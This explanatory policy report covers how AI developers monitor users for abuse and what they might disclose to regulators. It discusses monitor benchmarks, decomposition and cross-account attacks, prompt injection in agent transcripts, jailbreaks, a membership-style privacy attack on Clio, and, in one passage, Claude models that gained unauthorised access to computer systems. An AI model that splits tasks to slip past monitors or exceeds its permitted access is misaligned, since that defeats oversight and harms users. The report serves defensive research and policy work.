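# What Regulators Should Require AI Developers to Disclose About Monitoring Their Users

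## What is a usage monitoring pipeline, and who might be told about it?

A usage monitoring pipeline is the chain of logging, automated scanning, human review and enforcement that an AI developer uses to look for abuse of its models. People use large AI models through chat products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and through programming interfaces on which other businesses build their own products. Each developer sets rules for that use. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November 2026, anyone who breaks the rules or works around the safeguards may lose access. To enforce such rules, a developer has to find out who is breaking them, and it runs software over conversations because its staff could not read them all.

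Developers need such a chain because a model's own refusals are unreliable. The Institute for Law & AI notes in a commentary that researchers have "jailbroken" models, or gotten past their built-in restrictions, so a developer needs a way to notice misuse early and limit what the person can do next. The institute reads US law as generally allowing companies to monitor their services for this purpose. Anthropic reported in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its scanning models process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and put out.

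### One conversation, stage by stage

A hypothetical user of a consumer chatbot writes one evening that a former manager ruined his life, and asks how to find out when someone usually leaves the office. Two days later, from a second account, he asks how quickly the police reach a certain business park. He may be planning an attack or writing a crime novel.

The pipeline starts when the company stores what he typed and what the model answered. Google keeps text sent through the programming interface to its Gemini models for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Once Anthropic's systems have flagged a chat as a violation, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the scores attached to it for up to seven. Storage matters in this case because neither message means much without the other. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the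 same reason for the 30-day retention introduced with its Fable 5 model: the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and a company that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the connection. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets approved customers switch off storage for abuse monitoring. Outsiders can read about this option but cannot see how much traffic it keeps out of the log.

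The next stage is automated scanning, mostly by classifiers, which are models that score a message, conversation or account for a given kind of abuse. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools as well, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. When a score passes some threshold, the system raises a flag, an automated signal that something may break the rules and needs action or review. The developer chooses the threshold, and outsiders rarely know what it is. A low threshold flags the novelist along with the attacker, while a high one probably misses the invented user's first message.

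Some interventions happen before any person reviews the conversation. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives along with the user's words, to steer the answer away from harm. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether. A user may not notice the steering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had agreed to inform people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns.

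The software then groups the conversation with other activity. At this stage, which Microsoft calls "abuse pattern capture," a customer's score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Cross-conversation detection means finding abuse that shows only when several conversations or accounts are looked at together. Catching the invented user this way depends on whether the developer connects his two accounts and how far back it looks. The developer again makes these choices, and it has some reason not to disclose them.

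When the system raises a flag, the review process depends on the developer. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and then find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. Microsoft uses another AI model to review flags by default, and employees step in when the model's confidence is too low. Microsoft also exempts some customers from human review, and concedes that detection "may be less accurate" as a result. Under the enterprise arrangement that Anthropic began to offer in 2026, flags go to the customer's own staff, so people outside the developer may decide whether a flag was right. Outsiders do not see what share of flags any person reads, how long flags wait in the queue, or how often reviewers overrule the software.

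Enforcement can be mild or severe. Google lists an email to the customer, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure of the account. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Outsiders can't see which conduct earns which penalty, or whether two people who did the same thing received the same one. Users can appeal a penalty they think is a mistake. However, OpenAI's overview of its moderation, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), states that the company "may" notify people of the details and reasons for a penalty, so it is unclear how many learn enough to contest it. Outsiders also can't tell whether the person who hears the appeal made the original decision.

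Few cases reach the last stage, referral, in which a developer decides on its own initiative to report a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps its criteria flexible because someone planning violence may never spell out the target, means and timing in a chat. The invented user has named a target and hinted at a time. Whether that is enough depends on how the company's investigators interpret "credible", and two careful investigators might well disagree. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material separately, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement.

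### Measuring whether the monitor is right

Five measures describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose, for example, that users hold 1,000 conversations in a day and 10 of them are abusive. Prevalence, the share of all traffic that contains a given kind of abuse, caught or not, is 1%. The monitor scans 900 of the conversations, so its coverage, the share of traffic it scans, is 90%. Two of the 10 abusive conversations are among the 100 it doesn't scan, and it flags six of the other eight. Its recall, the share of real abuse it catches, is therefore six out of 10, or 60%.

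The monitor also flags nine of the 990 harmless conversations, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, is about 0.9%. Six of its fifteen flags are real abuse, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 40%.

So a company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate below 1% while most of its flags were on innocent people. It could also report a recall of 75% (six out of eight) by leaving out the conversations it never scanned. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since reviewers look at flags anyway. Recall and prevalence are much harder, because somebody has to look for abuse in conversations that the monitor didn't flag or never scanned.

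### What a developer can disclose

People use the word "transparency" for three quite different kinds of disclosure. A developer can describe its monitoring system, including which tools it runs, who reviews flags, and what the penalties are. OpenAI's moderation page does this but gives no counts. A developer can also publish statistics, as Anthropic (2025) did when it reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Or it can share the usage data itself, either the conversations or an anonymised version of them.

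A user can learn from a description that an appeals process exists, but not whether appeals ever succeed. Statistics without a description are hard to interpret, since bans may rise because of more abuse, better detection or a lower threshold for banning. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, similarly complained that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Usage data would let an outsider check a company's claims directly, but it is also the only one of these disclosures that exposes users' own words to strangers.

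*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the three separately. It rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, including how a company enforces its usage policy, how often it does so, and whether it releases a representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories of use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the index changed many of its indicators between those years, so the size of the fall is a rough guide at best. A more reliable finding is that the use of models after release was among the topics on which companies were most opaque.

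Monitoring users also differs from monitoring a company's own AI agents, the models that carry out long tasks for the company with little supervision. Anthropic names misuse by people and "autonomous misbehavior" by models as separate dangers, and on July 30, 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Other work, including *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), addresses what developers should reveal about the models they run internally. Similar software may do both jobs, but a company that watches its own agents is not reading its customers' conversations. This report covers the monitoring of users, including users who direct agents of their own.

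### Who could be told

A developer can disclose information to some audiences without publishing it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure is not all-or-nothing, because different audiences want different information and use it for different purposes. For usage monitoring, the audiences that matter are the public, vetted researchers, independent auditors and regulators.

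Members of the public could use the information to decide what to type into a chatbot, and journalists and business customers could use it to compare companies. But the public also includes the company's competitors and the people the monitor is supposed to catch. Vetted researchers, who have had their identity and purpose checked and have accepted conditions on what they may do, could study samples of usage and estimate how common a kind of abuse is. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, want regulators to make companies give access to such researchers and to external assessors.

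An independent auditor could examine the system more closely, reading thresholds and test results in confidence and recalculating recall from the company's own logs. How much to tell the public is a separate decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists options for what to disclose about an independent review of an AI developer: nothing, only that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Disclosing only that a review took place avoids most of the risks of publishing findings but offers little assurance.

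Where a statute gives them the power, regulators can demand the same figures from every company and penalise one that refuses. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments request data such as usage by economic sector and the purposes for which people use AI, so that officials can focus on the most common uses. The obstacles they list are that users expect privacy, reports of misuse could instruct other wrongdoers, and usage figures may reveal market gaps to competitors. One way around the privacy problem is for users to donate their conversations by consent, as in the research dataset WildChat. Stein and Dunlop also warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, which is a strong reason not to give regulators conversations but hardly applies to error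 rates.

There is some support for giving these audiences different levels of detail. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving finer detail for trusted technical bodies. They were discussing models of how AI might cause harm, so their view applies to monitoring only by analogy. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is more directly relevant: an authority can require disclosure of error rates without helping anyone game a system. But they mainly have in mind people seeking a favourable decision, such as loan and job applicants, and a criminal who probes a classifier every day may gain more from a published error rate than those applicants would.

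It also matters whether disclosure is voluntary. European law requires Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) and prescribes templates for it. OpenAI has voluntarily promised a Community Safety Report, which *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says is due in 2027. A company that reports voluntarily can choose which figures to publish and can stop reporting. Cofone and Strandburg would not leave the decision to the company, because a firm that claims to need secrecy may be protecting the public from abusers or itself from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Regulators therefore have to decide which facts about monitoring each audience should receive, and which of those facts developers must disclose.

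## How do developers detect abuse that is spread across many conversations?

Developers detect abuse that is spread across many conversations by keeping a record of past use and comparing new activity with it. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't make that comparison. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The request is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but the rest of the account's activity might show which is happening.

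People can divide a harmful project into smaller requests, each of which many harmless users also make. To detect the project, a developer has to look beyond single messages to whole conversations, then to one account's activity over time, to groups of linked accounts, and finally to the combined information of several companies. Broader monitoring can catch more abuse, but it requires the developer to keep more data about more people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

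### Single messages

Scanning single messages requires no stored history, because software can score a message and then discard it. It is also cheap. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a screening system that adds only about 1% to computing costs. A small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. According to the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. It already goes a step beyond scanning single messages, because it judges each reply in the context of the conversation.

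Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so the AUC doesn't describe performance at the particular threshold a developer chooses. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common harmful examples are, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still have low precision on a real service.

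In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used the AUC to measure how much a message-level classifier misses. They gave Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, some prompts derived from dangerous questions that leading models refuse and others derived from questions that the models answer freely. The classifier's AUC was 0.71 when the prompts from dangerous questions were jailbreaks, and 0.60, not far above chance, when they were pieces of divided tasks. Training the classifier on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The higher figures are probably better than a developer would get in practice, because it would rarely have examples of the exact attacks it was about to face.

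### Whole conversations

A conversation-level monitor takes in everything that the user and the model have written so far. The developer has to hold the text only while the conversation lasts, and the model needs that text anyway. The main constraint is computing cost. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, set out a simple model of it:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written)

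A monitor that checks messages separately processes each message once. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation whenever a message arrives processes a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 messages for a conversation of *n* messages. That is 210 for a conversation of 20 messages and 5,050 for one of 100. The gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor need not run at every message. Developers can also save money by using a small model as the monitor. On divided tasks, the AUC stayed at 0.90 or above even with a model of two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

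The three researchers, from the University of Oxford, published this cost model in October 2026 as part of a larger test. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using tools such as email and web search. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Others contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, which the agent then obeys as though the user had given it. The user may be the victim here. The researchers added harmless transcripts for comparison, and others in which the agent refuses the harmful request.

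They then ran 17 monitor configurations over the transcripts. Most were general-purpose language models instructed to score suspicion from 1 to 10, and they differed in how much of the transcript they received and what they had to judge. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on both threats, with AUCs of 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on injections. A monitor that received the same transcripts but judged the content of the requests scored 0.96 on divided tasks and only 0.52 on injections. A developer that tested its monitors only on divided tasks would therefore have had a slight reason to choose the content-based one, even though it detected injections little better than chance.

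The results on timing were much worse. In each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the harmful goal, and they credited a monitor only if its first flag fell inside that window. On divided tasks, the best configuration flagged about 50% of harmful transcripts within the window, although it could catch 93% regardless of timing. Most of the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some were only slightly early, and allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five configurations by 14 to 27 percentage points. How much early flags matter depends on what the developer does with them. A human reviewer might find them useful, but a system that blocks users automatically would block some of them based on a guess.

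With most of the models tested, the action-based monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first sign of harm. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A developer enforcing a usage policy might not, because a person who is refused help with a crime has still asked for it. Two developers with identical monitors could therefore publish quite different false positive rates.

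The benchmark has clear weaknesses. One AI model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and other models decided where the harm began. When two of those models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers also let each monitor wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would mean up to 100,000 false flags a day on a service with a million harmless daily conversations. Because the transcripts are independent of one another, the benchmark does not test whether a monitor can connect separate sessions or linked accounts.

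### One account over time

To follow a user across conversations, the developer has to store something about that user between them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes an October 2025 OpenAI statement that the company focused on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic has explained step by step how one of its systems works.

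Anthropic used a method it calls hierarchical summarisation to monitor a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result, along with details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's input at once, so a model can then write a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report includes a rating of how harmful the use appears and cites the interactions that support it. A member of staff who reads the report and agrees that it suggests a violation then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

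Staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of abuse the system finds. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the reports on users against human reviewers' judgments, but did not publish the results.

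Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful activity the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. It also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might well have missed these attempts. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as it does to the original conversations. This seems right, because a summary of someone's activity over a month could reveal more than any one chat. A separate Anthropic system, Clio, looks for broad patterns across many users instead of examining individuals.

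Developers can use less computation by keeping a running record of each user's most suspicious prompts. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested one on simulated users with histories of between 10 and 400 prompts. The record held up to 30 prompts, ordered from most to least harmful. Whenever the user sent a new prompt, a language model read the record and labelled the user harmful or harmless. Because the record keeps the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent, old evidence stays in it as the history grows. The method needs little storage and only one additional model call.

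The record raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a fairly large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard, which the researchers had already trained for the task. The benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to work out how several prompts fit together. In harder tests, the false positive rate still rose significantly for every classifier the researchers tried.

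The record also leaves out most of the context. A crime novelist's thirty most alarming prompts, without the chapters in between, could look a lot like an attacker's. Summaries include the harmless activity too, but the developer has to pay for a model to read all the conversations.

Neither method can detect abuse across conversations that the developer does not store, such as those of Azure customers who have switched off storage for abuse monitoring. A developer might scan every message it receives and still have account histories for only part of its traffic, so a single figure for coverage would hide the difference.

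Both methods also depend on the developer knowing which conversations belong to the same person. The invented user from the previous section has two accounts, so each account's history would contain only one fairly ordinary question.

### Linked accounts

Developers can connect accounts by looking for requests that resemble each other. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this as requests arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups the request with similar earlier requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, or a new request is suspicious enough on its own, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they are part of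 one attack.

Grouping requests reduces computation because the software compares each new request with one average per group rather than with every stored request. Having a language model read several requests together takes much more computation, but this happens rarely, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks on computer systems in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. A standard monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught 75% at a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%.

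Real services probably have a much higher proportion of harmless traffic than that, and Brown and colleagues (2026) report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A false positive rate of 1.5% is also high for a large service, since it would interrupt about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months. They reused variants of the same attempt across accounts, so the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which were outside its original purpose. The researchers improved the monitor in response to the tests but say it does not solve the problem.

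Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *TwinGate* that the developer has no reliable information about accounts. They trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if the wording has little in common. Such a model could easily group harmless people who are interested in the same subject, so TwinGate uses another model to check whether a request closely repeats an earlier one. If it does, the system applies the earlier decision. In tests on harmful aims absent from its training, TwinGate caught more than 76%, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

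That rate looks far better than the clustering monitor's 1.5%, but the two are not directly comparable, because TwinGate's is measured per request and a conversation may contain dozens of requests. Both papers also count an attack as caught if the monitor stops any one of its requests, so some attackers may have obtained useful answers before that.

TwinGate's figures give a rough idea of how much hardware this kind of memory needs. The system runs on four graphics processors and can handle more than 1,700 requests a second. One processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can search about six million past requests, or about an hour of traffic at full speed, before it slows down sharply. A developer could buy more hardware, and TwinGate can merge similar old requests to save space. TwinGate still performed well with a store a quarter the size of the traffic. But the researchers reject indefinite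 storage because of both privacy and cost, so a developer has to decide how far back to look.

Later work suggests that developers may need account information to detect this kind of abuse. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that without reliable linking of accounts, the defences tested either missed abuse or blocked too many harmless users. Developers could link accounts more reliably by verifying identities or by keeping payment and network details for longer. Either measure would take some protection away from people with good reasons to use a chatbot anonymously, such as someone asking about an abusive partner.

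### Several companies

Even a developer that linked its own accounts perfectly would not know what its users did elsewhere. If the invented user had put his second question to another company's chatbot, neither company would have seen both questions. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that the people behind a campaign may use different AI models at different points in their work. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) points out that someone banned by one company can move to another.

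Developers already share some of what they learn through public threat reports. De Mello Barreto argues for adding a central reporting system through which one developer could alert others to risks. Existing collections of AI incidents, such as the Responsible AI Collaborative's, rely on press coverage, so they miss most of the failed attempts and suspicious behaviour that only developers see.

One possible model is the US rule that online services must report any child sexual abuse material they detect but have no duty to search for it. Another is California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which would similarly have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. But, as de Mello Barreto notes, a company that must report whatever it finds may decide to look less. It could even make looking impossible, for instance by moving its models onto users'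 own devices.

The other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. An AI equivalent would require developers to keep records even if they would prefer not to monitor their users. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting this requirement to specific high-risk patterns and making the government go through a legal process before seeing the records.

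Both precedents deal with an easier problem than detecting divided projects. Two companies can recognise the same illegal image by its digital fingerprint, and a bank can tell when a payment exceeds a set amount. A question about police response times has no such marker. To connect it to a related question asked elsewhere, companies would have to share users' questions or identifying details before anyone had good evidence of abuse.

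Sharing only confirmed bans would be more practical and expose far fewer people. It would help with users who move to another company after a ban, though not with those who used several models from the start. It would also spread mistakes. If one company banned a novelist in error, others might close her accounts too, and an appeal to the first company might not reopen them.

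## How can usage be summarised without exposing the people in it?

Developers can summarise usage without exposing individuals by having a model describe each conversation in general terms and then releasing only the descriptions that fit many people. This is usually called privacy-preserving aggregation. The account histories in the previous section, by contrast, collect everything one person has done. Summaries could show outsiders how people use and misuse a model without a stranger reading anyone's chats. The difficulty is making sure nobody can identify a person from a summary.

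### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best documented of these systems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design, including the instructions it gives its models.

An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and a question, such as what task the user wants done. A small, cheap Claude model answers the question for every conversation, under instructions to leave out anything private. For the invented user with a grudge against his former manager, the answer might be that the user wants to know when someone usually leaves the office. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Ordinary code can handle some facets, such as the number of messages, without a model.

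Clio then converts each answer into an embedding and groups similar answers using k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means picks *k* central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The analyst sets *k*, which can be many thousands. Clio discards any group, or cluster, with too few conversations or separate accounts, so one very active user can't form a cluster alone.

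For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to omit private details. A model then scores the description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person or a small group, and 3 means it might narrow the search to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score below 3. It arranges the rest in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad heading such as writing assistance to a specific one such as help with a dark comedy.

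Tamkin and colleagues estimated that summarising 100,000 conversations this way would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason for publishing nothing.

The main published evidence of Clio's accuracy is still a set of tests from 2024, which used models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. To test privacy, the researchers ran an automated checker over 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, in about 1.5% of the summaries of single chats, and in none of the final cluster descriptions. The checker was itself a language model, so the evidence for privacy depended on how that model classified information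 as private. It had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples, some of which the researchers had altered by inserting fictional details such as names and addresses.

Anthropic still uses the method for research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied whether conversations with Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It covered about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025, and no person reviewed the raw text.

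Clio's main limitation for anyone interested in abuse is that it can't find a rare but serious case, because it drops small clusters to protect privacy. It would probably discard the invented user with a tiny cluster or absorb them into a bland one about office hours. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of behaviour is absent.

### The safety version

Anthropic runs a different version of Clio to enforce its rules, with the minimum cluster sizes and the automated privacy check switched off. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a small number of authorised staff can trace this version's results back to individual accounts. Descriptions of Clio as anonymous therefore apply only to the research version. The enforcement version also covers some API traffic, which the 2024 research left out.

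Anthropic's staff used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and banned them. Another cluster led staff to a set of automated accounts that used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. In a third investigation, they found people reselling access to Claude. Before the 2024 US elections, staff used Clio to look for political misuse, and most of what they removed was ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. They did not ban anyone because of a cluster alone.

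Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. A Claude model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Clusters where the measures disagreed pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often flagged discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, apparently because CVs are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged 31% of conversations.

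The researchers treated the model's concern scores as the truth, so the comparison can't show whether the scores or the monitors were wrong in a given case. It also doesn't give a recall figure. But it let Anthropic publish a list of harmless activities that its monitors tended to flag, without quoting any users.

### Three outside groups try it

In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers choose the questions for studies of its usage data. The researchers came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers.

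Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the terms of the partnerships, which began in February. Each group designed its own study. Anthropic could review the results on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups were free to publish their findings, including any that embarrassed the company. Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose groups it already knew and trusted.

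The researchers wrote their questions, tested them on WildChat, a public collection of donated chats, and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions, and Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. The researchers never saw these conversations. They received descriptions of clusters, each of which Anthropic staff had read first. The groups had around 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up, and Anthropic asked for some corrections to how its method was described.

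All the conversations came from individual accounts, free or paid. Anthropic excluded its Team and Enterprise customers and all API users. METR's sample came from the coding tool Claude Code and included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. A regulator could not use samples like these to learn about abuse by business customers or through the API.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's behaviour to users' feelings. For instance, users seemed more positive when Claude was warm. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic might not have asked these questions, or might have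 asked them differently, which is a good argument for giving outside researchers access.

The groups had more trouble with the wording of their questions. Claude answers whatever it is asked about every conversation, even when the conversation contains nothing relevant. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running. If a user only wants book recommendations, Claude might answer that the user dislikes running and prefers to sit down. Likewise, if Claude is asked to name a problem in each conversation, it will always name one. Anthropic's staff usually avoid this by rewording their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Testing on WildChat helped only somewhat. Its users are more casual than Claude's, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories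 on the real data. The errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category.

Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Among the remaining clusters with written descriptions, it altered or removed 1.9% of Stanford's (holding 4.28% of the conversations), 3.33% of Oxford's (3.85%) and 1.8% of METR's (2.96%). Each time, it told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. It passed on most clusters describing misuse unchanged, but held back those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It also published the data that the groups received.

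These percentages are small, and the researchers seem to have been free under the contract to reach their own conclusions. They had less control over the evidence, because Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share. No outsider checked the withheld clusters against the stated reasons for withholding them.

The appendix also describes the limits of the clusters. Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly, so a cluster's title can sound worse than its typical conversation. For example, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. In its 2024 work, Anthropic validated accuracy on questions about topics, but not on questions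 about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is. A regulator could learn from Clio-style summaries what kinds of misuse occur, but a set of fixed categories with a count for each would be a better way to measure how common they are.

### An attack and an audit

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) have since shown in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's protections can fail. They built their own copy of Clio, ran it on a mix of artificial medical chats and real chats from WildChat, and tried to discover the illness mentioned in a target's chat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant chats and read the published summaries.

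The attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and when it gave an answer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. A language model guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22% of cases. The 65% comes from a version of Clio built on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. With Claude models, which the real Clio uses, the attack recovered the illness in 17% of cases, and every answer it gave was correct.

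Larger samples offered more protection. In a further test with Claude models, the attacker knew five symptoms and succeeded against 26 of 100 targets when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, but against only two when it analysed 100,000. The pilot samples were even larger. If the attack worked on two in a hundred real patients, it would still be a serious breach, and the attacker would know that the answers were reliable.

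The automated privacy check had the worst result. Across the four model families tested, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 clusters, and the check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score. Its reasoning was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age, gender and symptoms are common details, but together those details can point to one person. The check's 98% score in 2024 came from examples with more obvious giveaways, so that score was a poor guide to how well the check catches this kind of leak.

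Anthropic commissioned its own test for the pilot. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the clusters it was about to publish and a document describing the privacy harms it wanted to prevent. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation because the link exposed no person, small group or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and to run the same linking test itself before future releases.

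The audit and the attack tested different things. The Imperial team used only what Anthropic published. It did not plant conversations or examine whether Anthropic's monitoring catches abuse. Anthropic had considered planting and judged it impractical. It announces the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would then have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass both automated and human review.

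Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded. They argue that opening Clio to outside researchers creates people who know a study's design in advance, and that those people have acquaintances. They add that Clio's privacy now rests mainly on the difficulty of inserting large numbers of conversations, which malicious users reportedly already do routinely. They think an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems most likely today.

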